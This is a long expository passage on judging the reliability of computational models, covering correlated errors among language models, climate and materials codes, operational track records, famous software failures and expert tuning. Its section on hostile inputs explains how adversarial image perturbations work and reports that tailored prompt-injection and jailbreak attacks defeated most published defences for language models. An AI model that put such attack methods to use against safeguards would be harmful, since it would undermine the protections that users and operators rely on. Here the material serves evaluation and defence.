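|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 14–15 | 0.37–0.60 | 1.6–2.4 |

Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, so three people would count as about 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may come from the tests, since a wrong answer key makes every good model look wrong on the same item. In the estimation study, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

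Choosing models from different companies may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve. The estimation study did not detect any difference between models of the same family and models of different families.

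Even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and their errors correlate at r, this happens at a rate of:

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + r × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

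Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both then accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. But if the more diverse second model is also less accurate, and accepts 25% of false claims, the rate rises to 9.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice with 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly. People who want fewer shared errors should therefore look for a more accurate second model before looking for one from a different family.

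They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. After the models' bias towards "yes" was removed, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses the rest because two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one never contradict themselves.

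*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. The vote may have done worse partly because it gave weak and strong models equal weight. The study also found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That conclusion is doubtful because, if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

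### Materials codes and climate models

Physicists have made good use of agreement among programs in density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of materials from the density of their electrons. The exact equations contain a term that nobody knows how to write down, so researchers use an approximate formula for it. Many groups have written programs that solve the resulting equations with different numerical methods.

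In 2016 Kurt Lejaeghere and colleagues published a comparison of 15 such programs in *Science*. The programs calculated how the energy of 71 crystals, each made of a single element, changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. All the calculations used the same approximate formula, PBE. Recent programs differed about as little as high-precision experiments do, while some older methods agreed less well. In 2024 Emanuele Bosoni and colleagues extended the comparison to 960 crystals. They first checked two especially precise programs against each other, then used the results to test and improve nine other approaches.

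This agreement is strong evidence that the programs solve their equations correctly. For a coding mistake in one program to go unnoticed, programs that work differently would need mistakes with nearly the same effect across hundreds of materials. The older methods differed more, which also shows that the comparison could reveal imprecision.

The agreement doesn't show whether PBE is accurate, because every program used it. PBE gives silicon a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) of about 0.6 electronvolts, but the measured value is about 1.1. Two programs that agree on 0.6 would both pass verification, yet an engineer who used that value to design a solar cell would be badly misled.

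Climate modellers want to use agreement among models as evidence that their equations and approximations describe the real climate. The models differ in many formulas, which should strengthen that evidence, but they are not fully independent because modelling centres build new versions from old ones and borrow whole components from one another. Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman showed in 2013 that related models produce similar patterns of temperature and rainfall. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that an ensemble of 24 climate models was equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

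Models without common code can still share an error if their developers rely on the same incomplete science. For example, many climate models produce a second band of heavy tropical rain south of the equator in the Pacific, where observations show much less rain. Judging by the number of models that agree would therefore lead a scientist to the wrong conclusion.

In 2011, Wendy Parker examined several arguments that a prediction is likely to be true when climate models agree on it, and found that the models of the time did not meet the arguments' conditions. For example, agreement would make a prediction likely if scientists had reason to think that at least one of the models was right about it, but that is usually what they are trying to find out. *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* also criticizes the claim that agreement among models confirms a result in the way that varied evidence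 does.

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd is more optimistic. She points out that climate models share a causal core, in which greenhouse gases trap heat, and that scientists have separate evidence for this core and for many of the models' other parts. She argues that when models with varied but individually supported assumptions all reproduce the warming of the 20th century, their agreement supports the core.

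Lloyd's argument works for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, which rests on laboratory physics and many kinds of observation. It is less convincing for a projection of, say, summer rainfall in one region in 2080, which may depend on weakly supported cloud formulas that several models share. Scientists can check models separately by comparing past projections with what happened.

### Equal test scores and unequal behaviour

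Developers can easily vary a learned model by retraining it from different random starting weights. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, did this for several tasks, including recognizing objects and detecting eye disease. The retrained networks scored almost equally on held-out data, but their accuracy varied much more under changed conditions, such as distorted photographs or eye images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

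This can happen because many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Suppose that in a hospital's training scans, tumours nearly always appear alongside a marker that a doctor placed on the skin. A network can score well by recognizing tumours, markers or some mixture of the two, and its random starting weights may determine which it learns. Testing on held-out scans from the same hospital cannot distinguish these networks. Oreskes and colleagues similarly objected that different assumptions in groundwater models can fit the same data, but with neural networks, developers can produce fifty rivals in a week and look for cases where the networks' outputs differ.

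To choose between the rivals, developers run stress tests. They may change the data by removing the markers, blurring the images or using another hospital's scans, or they may report accuracy separately for different groups of patients. Separate figures are useful because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a network is right for 97% of adults and 77% of children, and a tenth of the test patients are children. Its overall score is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77, or 95%. At a clinic where half the patients are children, it would be right only 87% of the time.

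That prediction works because the new clinic has the same kinds of patients in a different mix. If the inputs are of a new kind, the old scores may not help, as when the network that replaced part of a climate model was run with oceans warmer than any in its training data.

Even a small, unintended change in the test data can lower a model's accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test. Those that did better on the old test mostly did better on the new one too, so the old scores were still useful for choosing between models, but not for predicting how often the chosen model would be right.

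Passing a stress test shows only that a model works under the changes the testers thought to try. Bowyer and colleagues were able to expose the face classifier's flaw with a third collection of portraits because they already suspected that it was responding to where the pictures came from.

### Hostile inputs

A model's performance on randomly changed images may be almost no guide to its performance on images that someone has changed on purpose. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each number in an image by a weight, add up the results and answer "panda" if the total is positive. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and someone changes every number by 0.007, too little for a person to notice.

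- If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.03.
- If an attacker raises each number that has a negative weight and lowers each number that has a positive one, every change pushes the same way, and the total falls by about 10.5.

The deliberate change is nearly 400 times as effective as the random one, though it changes no pixel by more than the random one does. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used this reasoning in 2014 to attack a real network. The network had classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they changed each number in the image by 0.007, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

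Failure rates from ordinary use therefore mean little when somebody is trying to cause a failure. A network that misreads one image in a billion may be excellent for sorting holiday photographs, but an attacker who finds that image can use it to make the network fail every time. Schmidt and Blatt mention possible attacks as a problem for all four of Durán and Formanek's sources of reliability, and suggest that robustness analysis may need to be broader and continue for as long as people use the system.

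Adding a second network is not a dependable defence, because the two networks' errors can be correlated. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data. An attacker can therefore search for images that fool their own network and then use them against somebody else's.

Testers try to find such inputs before attackers do, by searching for changes that make the model fail. Finding one proves that the model is vulnerable, but finding none may mean either that the model is secure or that the search was too weak. Only a proof that covers every allowed change can settle which.

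Weak searches have repeatedly misled researchers. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers. Seven worked mainly by hiding the information that standard attacks use to choose their changes. With attacks designed to get around this, they completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did something similar for language models, studying 12 defences against prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules or following an outsider's instructions. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The developers had mostly tested against fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can study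 the defence first and keep trying.

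## The record of a model in use

Once a model is in use, it runs under conditions that no tester thought to try, and people can count how often it fails. Engineers call an argument based on this count "proven in use". The count is only useful if people would have noticed any failures and the next use resembles the earlier ones.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a program has a probability p of failing each time somebody uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find out how high p could still be after a clean record, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

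1. Set (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a program with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%. A single failure in n uses raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

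The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, add that somebody must record every failure and all the time in use. They also say that fixing a bug usually turns a program into a different one, so the old record no longer applies.

A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the system. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,300 hours a year would still need about 900 years. The requirement is not excessive, however. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that if a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance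 of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate should expect after watching it run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for a further t hours is:

t<sub>0</sub> ÷ (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about how to represent having no opinion, but a different choice would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

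Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't solve the problem, as Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with data from an earlier experiment. The failure rate of one program fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as researchers removed bugs one at a time. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that a flight-control system needs, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

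There are exceptions, such as a system that receives only one input a day. Butler and Finelli calculate that if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing such a system takes just over a year. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's own earlier paper, says that faster computers have made very long simulated runs feasible, which leaves two main doubts: whether the test equipment works properly and whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never set a fixed limit on what people can show before a system enters service, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

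### Combining a record with earlier evidence

An observer rarely starts with no opinion. Engineers who built a program carefully and checked it thoroughly may be fairly sure that it has no dangerous faults at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of n flights without a failure as:

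P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

P is the probability that the program has no dangerous faults, and q is the chance that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The chance of n flights without failure is then P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n. The second term shrinks as the flights add up, but P does not. If P is 90%, then after 1,000 flights without failure the chance of another 1,000 is at least 97%, whatever the value of q. Someone with no prior opinion would put it at 50%.

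Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, while all aircraft of one type may make hundreds of millions over their lifetime. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. They think this explains how certification of airliner software already works. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar staged approach for self-driving cars.

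Zhao and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to deaths caused by self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe. A company that is already 90% sure its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one that is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

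The result depends mostly on the initial confidence of 90%, because the 69 million miles of driving add little. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the record only has to roughly double them. Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would still have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death. Good evidence for figures like the initial 90% is scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

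A change of conditions weakens the record further. Zhao and colleagues imagine that the cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and the company wants to use them in another. If it is 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death there, but if it is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first city required, because the company started there with strong evidence that its cars were safe. For the second city it has only a comparison, which has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

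In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give a similar example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because hazardous situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Under their assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 such summer scenarios. Extra winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

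### Scoring every weather forecast

Weather models can be checked every day, so their records are much fuller. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has scores from as far back as 1981 for its physics-based model, the IFS. In 2015, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so a five-day forecast was as good as a four-day one had been ten years earlier. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (2025) that the share of temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3% over the last 20 years.

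Better scores don't always mean a better model, since some years are easier to forecast than others. ECMWF therefore also scores forecasts from ERA5, which uses an older, fixed version of its model. In the latest year, the average error in the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead fell to just under 150 km, the lowest so far. But the error relative to ERA5 had been roughly constant for a few years, so part of the improvement came from cyclones that were easier to predict.

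ECMWF put a learned model, the AIFS, into routine use on 25 February 2025. On 1 July it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AIFS has 5% to 15% lower errors than the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For the large-scale flow of the atmosphere, Haiden and colleagues put the lead of the learned models at about a third of a day, similar to the IFS's lead over other centres' physics-based models.

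The same scores show that the AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS but tends to underestimate their strength. *Northern hemisphere midlatitude cyclone intensity biases in machine learning weather prediction models* tested seven learned models on more than 1,000 storms outside the tropics and found a similar pattern. The models predicted the storms' paths about as well as the IFS, but their ten-day forecasts of central pressure, a measure of a storm's strength, were off by more than 5 hectopascals. In 2026 ECMWF tried out a simple correction for tropical cyclones. Its *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* gives the example of Hurricane Fausto. The corrected forecasts from 20 July followed the hurricane's strengthening closely, while the uncorrected ones showed a storm that was too weak.

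A forecaster can rely on the AIFS for next week's temperatures, but should not use it alone to judge how strong a hurricane will be. The record also goes out of date. Haiden and colleagues find that the learned models' lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent data. ECMWF introduced a second version of the AIFS in 2026 and, according to its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), aims to combine learned and physics-based models, not to replace the physics-based ones.

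### Record-breaking weather

One might expect learned models to do worst in weather more extreme than any in their training data, whereas a physics-based model uses the same equations whether or not the weather breaks a record. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models with a single high-resolution run of the IFS, a physics-based model. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew with the margin over the old record.

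Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond the record* that this comparison does not show a failure to extrapolate. Each of the three models produces a single forecast and was trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature tomorrow is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 degrees. The best forecast of this kind is the average, 38. If the temperature turns out to be 40, the forecast is 2 degrees too low, and a researcher who looked only at days that reached 40 would find that even a perfect forecaster always underestimated the heat.

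A fairer test is whether an ensemble gives a record a realistic probability. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on heat records over land in 2022. They also included IFS forecasts with a standard statistical correction, since weather services usually correct a model's output before issuing it. All the figures below except those in the first column are for forecasts three days ahead:

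| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement over the IFS in predicting whether a record occurs | Records that occurred per record predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS with correction | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The corrected IFS missed as few records as the learned models did, but only because it predicted too many records. The learned models predicted about the right number.

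Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it beat every value from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and time of day. But the training data for WeatherNext 2 ran to 2021, so they may have included some of those temperatures. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 2022 with all the years from 1979 to 2021. They tested four learned ensembles, which beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range. For heat, the advantage grew as the records became more extreme, but for wind it shrank. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) gives similar results for tropical cyclones in 2025. The IFS ensemble had the worst scores in every category of storm and every ocean basin, though one basin had only three storms.

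These results are good evidence that learned ensembles can predict local records, but weaker evidence about weather unlike anything in the training data. A town's hottest March day on record may be no hotter than an ordinary July day there, or an ordinary March day somewhere else, and the training data contain many days of both kinds. Both comparisons of records also cover only one year.

The "observed" weather also comes partly from a model, which combines measurements into a complete map of the atmosphere. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, switching maps could reverse the ranking of the models. The two ensemble studies also disagree about the IFS, which predicted too few heat records according to Wessel and colleagues but too many of the most extreme ones according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Their different maps and definitions may explain this.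 Wessel and colleagues' main result also held when they used measurements from weather stations, so it doesn't depend on the choice of map.

### Past climate projections

Climate scientists have to wait decades to compare their projections with what happened, while weather forecasters wait only days. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Some of the others were wrong because they assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gases. When the team compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra trapped heat, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

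The main scenario in James Hansen's 1988 projection showed about 50% more warming than occurred. Much of the excess came from assuming that methane and the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would increase faster than they did. It is fair to correct for this when judging how well the model represents the climate, since it was never meant to predict what people would emit. But someone using the projection to plan a sea wall in 1988 would have had only the uncorrected figure.

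Later checks have also been favourable on the whole. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that 63% to 83% of the global warming projections by ExxonMobil's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared measured sea-level rise with a projection from a mid-1990s report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report had projected a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose about 9 cm. However, the report underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so errors elsewhere must have partly offset this. The close match in the total is therefore poor evidence that the ice-sheet projections were reliable, and melting ice could matter much more later this century.

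Climate models have a weaker record on regional patterns of warming than on the global average. Most simulate clear warming in the eastern tropical Pacific since about 1980, but observations show little warming or even slight cooling there. Some of the newest models also warm too fast overall, and the IPCC gave them less weight in its 2021 report.

Even the 14 good results out of 17 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the projections are not independent trials. The team compared all of them with largely the same few decades of warming. By 2007, simply extending the recent trend could have produced a decent projection. The projections from the 1970s are stronger evidence, since global temperatures had hardly risen in the previous three decades and there was no such trend to extend.

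Climate scientists usually replace a model long before anyone can check its projections, so most of the track record belongs to predecessors of the models in use today. That record strongly supports the link between greenhouse gases and global temperature, which the older and current models share. But nobody can yet check a projection for a world 3 degrees warmer, where clouds and ice sheets might behave differently.

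### Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused a navigation system and its software from Ariane 4. The original programmers had protected four variables against values that were too large. They left three others unprotected, including one related to horizontal velocity, because they believed these could never get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path and picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the software tried to store a number above 32,767, the largest that fitted in the space available. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the autopilot treated their error messages as flight data.

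Schäbe and Braband assume that the navigation system had worked on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, but that count runs to 2003, so the record before the accident was shorter. By the 3/n rule, even 116 missions without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.6% per launch. A longer record would not have helped, because Ariane 4's flight path kept the number within the limit on every launch. Durán writes that formal verification would have detected the mistake, but it would have done so only if the specification had included Ariane 5's speeds.

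The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. New operators were too slow to trigger it, but they got faster with practice. A clean record from their first months was therefore weak evidence of how safe the machine would be once they knew it well.

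The manufacturer of the Therac-25 also left out the separate hardware safety devices used in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, and relied on software instead. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found in their 1993 investigation that the Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but its safety devices prevented overdoses. Its good record was therefore evidence about the software and the safety devices together.

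The Therac-25's own record was also too short. Schäbe and Braband guess that hospitals had used it for about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. By the 3/n rule, a record of that length is consistent with a rate of up to 6 overdoses per 100,000 treatments. They estimate that the total had reached about 100,000 treatments by early 1987, and the six overdoses that had occurred by then match that rate. Reporting was poor as well. After early accidents, the manufacturer told hospitals that the machine could not have caused an overdose, so other hospitals had little reason to look for one.

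### Watson for Oncology and a sepsis alarm

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained IBM's Watson for Oncology to recommend treatments for cancer patients. Its record consisted mostly of how often its recommendations matched those of doctors. In a 2018 study of 638 breast cancer cases in Bangalore, they matched the local specialists' recommendations 93% of the time. The rate was only 49% for colon cancer in South Korea, and in China it was 96% for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer.

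Local medical practice differed. For example, doctors in East Asia often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug that is not approved in the United States. Insurance rules also affect which drugs they choose. None of these studies compared how long patients lived, so neither the disagreements nor the 93% agreement in Bangalore proved whether Watson was right.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, a medical records software company, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns doctors when patients are likely to develop sepsis. Epic had reported that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 63%, where guessing would give 50%. At the alarm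 threshold they used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

The hospital and its patients had changed, and so had the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria, while Epic had relied on hospital billing codes. The timing of the predictions also mattered. In 2024 another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted just those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors need the alarm before they begin ordering tests and treatment, but the higher figure includes predictions made afterwards, when those orders gave the model strong clues.

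## What experts contribute and how often they catch errors

A sepsis model whose alarms are mostly false could still be useful if doctors recognised the false ones and ignored them. Relying on doctors in this way is a form of expert control, which means the choices, checks and vetoes by which people with relevant knowledge build, run and interpret a model. These people do four main jobs:

- They choose the equations, data and settings.
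- They tune the model, which means calibrating its uncertain parameters until the output is realistic.
- They judge whether its results are plausible.
- They overrule results that they don't believe.

### Choosing equations, data and settings

Durán and Formanek count a wide range of people as experts on a simulation, including a physicist who knows the theory but has never seen the code and a programmer who knows little of the theory. They take their idea of expertise from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who think that people gain expertise by joining a group of experts and can lose it by staying away.

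They still call expert knowledge a weak source of reliability by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic. Two competent modellers may choose different formulas for turbulence and be equally confident, whereas a test with a manufactured solution should give the same result whoever runs it.

Law (2019), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, warns that some of what experts tell a modeller will invariably be incorrect, and recommends asking at least two of them about any important part of the system. The modeller should then write down every assumption and review the list with the experts in a face-to-face meeting before programming starts. When Law did this for a model of a transportation system, the experts found that a significant percentage of the sponsoring company's assumptions were wrong.

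Durán's later account gives more weight to this kind of teamwork, which philosophers call the division of cognitive labour. A team uses modules that other people wrote, instruments that others calibrated and statistical methods that others tested. Durán considers this a strength, because one member may notice what another overlooks. But members can only catch each other's mistakes if their knowledge overlaps. Law's experts could correct the company because they knew the same transportation system. If only one biologist on a team understands a data set, nobody else is likely to notice her mistakes about it.

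Durán also cites an experiment by Jan van Rijn and Frank Hutter in which deep learning models performed differently depending on how each researcher chose the settings. The blind trials of simulations suggested similar differences between users.

*Verification and Validation of Earth System Models* (Easterbrook, 2010) explains which checks climate modellers can automate when they change their code. Automated tests can confirm that the model still runs, that stopping and restarting it doesn't alter the results, and that no water or energy disappears. Modellers have to judge for themselves whether a slightly different simulated climate is acceptable, because there is rarely a correct result to compare it with.

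Modellers can still collect evidence for that decision. To test a new cloud formula, they may run both the old and new formulas at every time step but use only the old one's output. They can also start about 60 short runs from observed weather and see how each version behaves over the first few days. These tests take much less computing time than a full run, which can take weeks.

### How climate modellers tune

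Small errors in simulated clouds can make a large difference to temperature. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. If a model absorbs 4 watts too much, an error of less than 2%, it will eventually become roughly 3 degrees too warm, since doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about the same amount of extra heat. Nobody can calculate clouds that accurately from theory, so modellers tune them. A typical procedure is:

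1. Run the atmosphere model with observed sea temperatures, and compare the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere.
2. Adjust a few uncertain parameters, such as how quickly cloud droplets turn into rain, until the difference between the two is realistic.
3. Connect the ocean model and check that the global temperature is steady and about right.
4. Check rainfall, winds and sea ice, and go back if the adjustments have spoiled them.

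Frédéric Hourdin and colleagues surveyed climate modelling centres for a 2017 paper, and 22 of the 23 that replied said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as the energy balance right. Hourdin and colleagues urged centres to document their tuning, which many had described only briefly or not at all. Also in 2017, Gavin Schmidt and colleagues compared six American centres and found that they differed over whether to tune their models explicitly to the record of past warming.

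A modelling centre that tunes its model to the record of warming since the 19th century cannot count the match as independent evidence. *How to cope with climate's complexity* (2008) called this problem a "risk of tautology". In 2020, Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner gave an unusually frank account of how they tuned a model at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany. An early version warmed by about 7 degrees when carbon dioxide doubled. They adjusted its clouds to bring this down to about 3 degrees, so that the model would match the observed warming.

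### Discounting models that warmed too fast

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the models available for the IPCC's 2021 report, it ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees. Earlier reports had mostly given each model's temperature projection equal weight, but doing so in 2021 would have raised the average because a group of models had very high sensitivities.

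The report therefore estimated the sensitivity from studies of how clouds and other processes respond to warming, the measured warming since the 19th century, and reconstructions of much older climates. It gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees and a very likely range of 2 to 5. It then used this estimate and the observed warming to constrain the projections of global temperature, so the hottest models had less influence.

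The experts had good reasons from outside the models for discarding results. Jiang Zhu and colleagues used CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5 degrees, to simulate the last ice age. The simulated planet was about 11 degrees colder than before industrialization, while geological evidence points to a difference of 5 to 7 degrees. They later traced much of the problem to the model's treatment of clouds, including an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles. Correcting the limit and using shorter time steps for the clouds reduced the sensitivity to about 4 degrees. Zhu and colleagues had largely succeeded in tracing a climate model's failure to particular parts, which Lenhard and Winsberg doubted scientists could do.

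The observed warming is a less fair test because a model whose developers tuned it to match that record will pass almost automatically, while the test can still expose flaws in models that weren't tuned to it.

### Judging whether the output looks right

A simulation has face validity, according to Law, if its results are consistent with how experts believe the system behaves. US Air Force analysts checked a model of the service's personnel system by looking at its results for the existing personnel policy, pointing out discrepancies, and repeating the exercise until the model seemed to behave like the real system. War simulations often depend on such reviews because they contain many models that nobody can evaluate separately. *Büyük Ölçekli Benzetim Projelerinde Görünüş Geçerleme*, a Turkish paper on large simulation projects, notes that there is no standard method for conducting these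 reviews.

Experts can only partly check a model's output because, as Law points out, if they knew exactly what output to expect, nobody would need the model. They can recognise gross errors, but they may reject a correct result that surprises them or accept a wrong one that fits their expectations. Presentation can also sway them. Law recalls a newly promoted manager at a candy-packaging plant who knew nothing about the model but said "That's my system!" as soon as he saw an animation of it.

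Expectations are better evidence when experts record them before seeing the results. Durán and Formanek mention that Ajelli and colleagues described the gap in size between their two simulated epidemics as "expected". If researchers call a result expected only after seeing it, readers can't tell whether a different result would have worried the researchers.

Experts are most useful when they know something that the data don't show. Durán discusses a network trained to predict the risk from pneumonia, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, and the network had learned from those outcomes. If a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, patients could have died. The developers noticed the pattern in the 1990s, in a set of readable rules that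 another program had learned from the same data. They could easily have missed it if they had looked only at the network's overall accuracy.

In a stricter version of face validation, modelled on the Turing test, experts try to tell real data from simulated data without knowing which is which. If they can, their reasons help the modellers improve the simulation. Law describes a test of this kind that showed an animation of simulated traffic beside one based on video of a real freeway.

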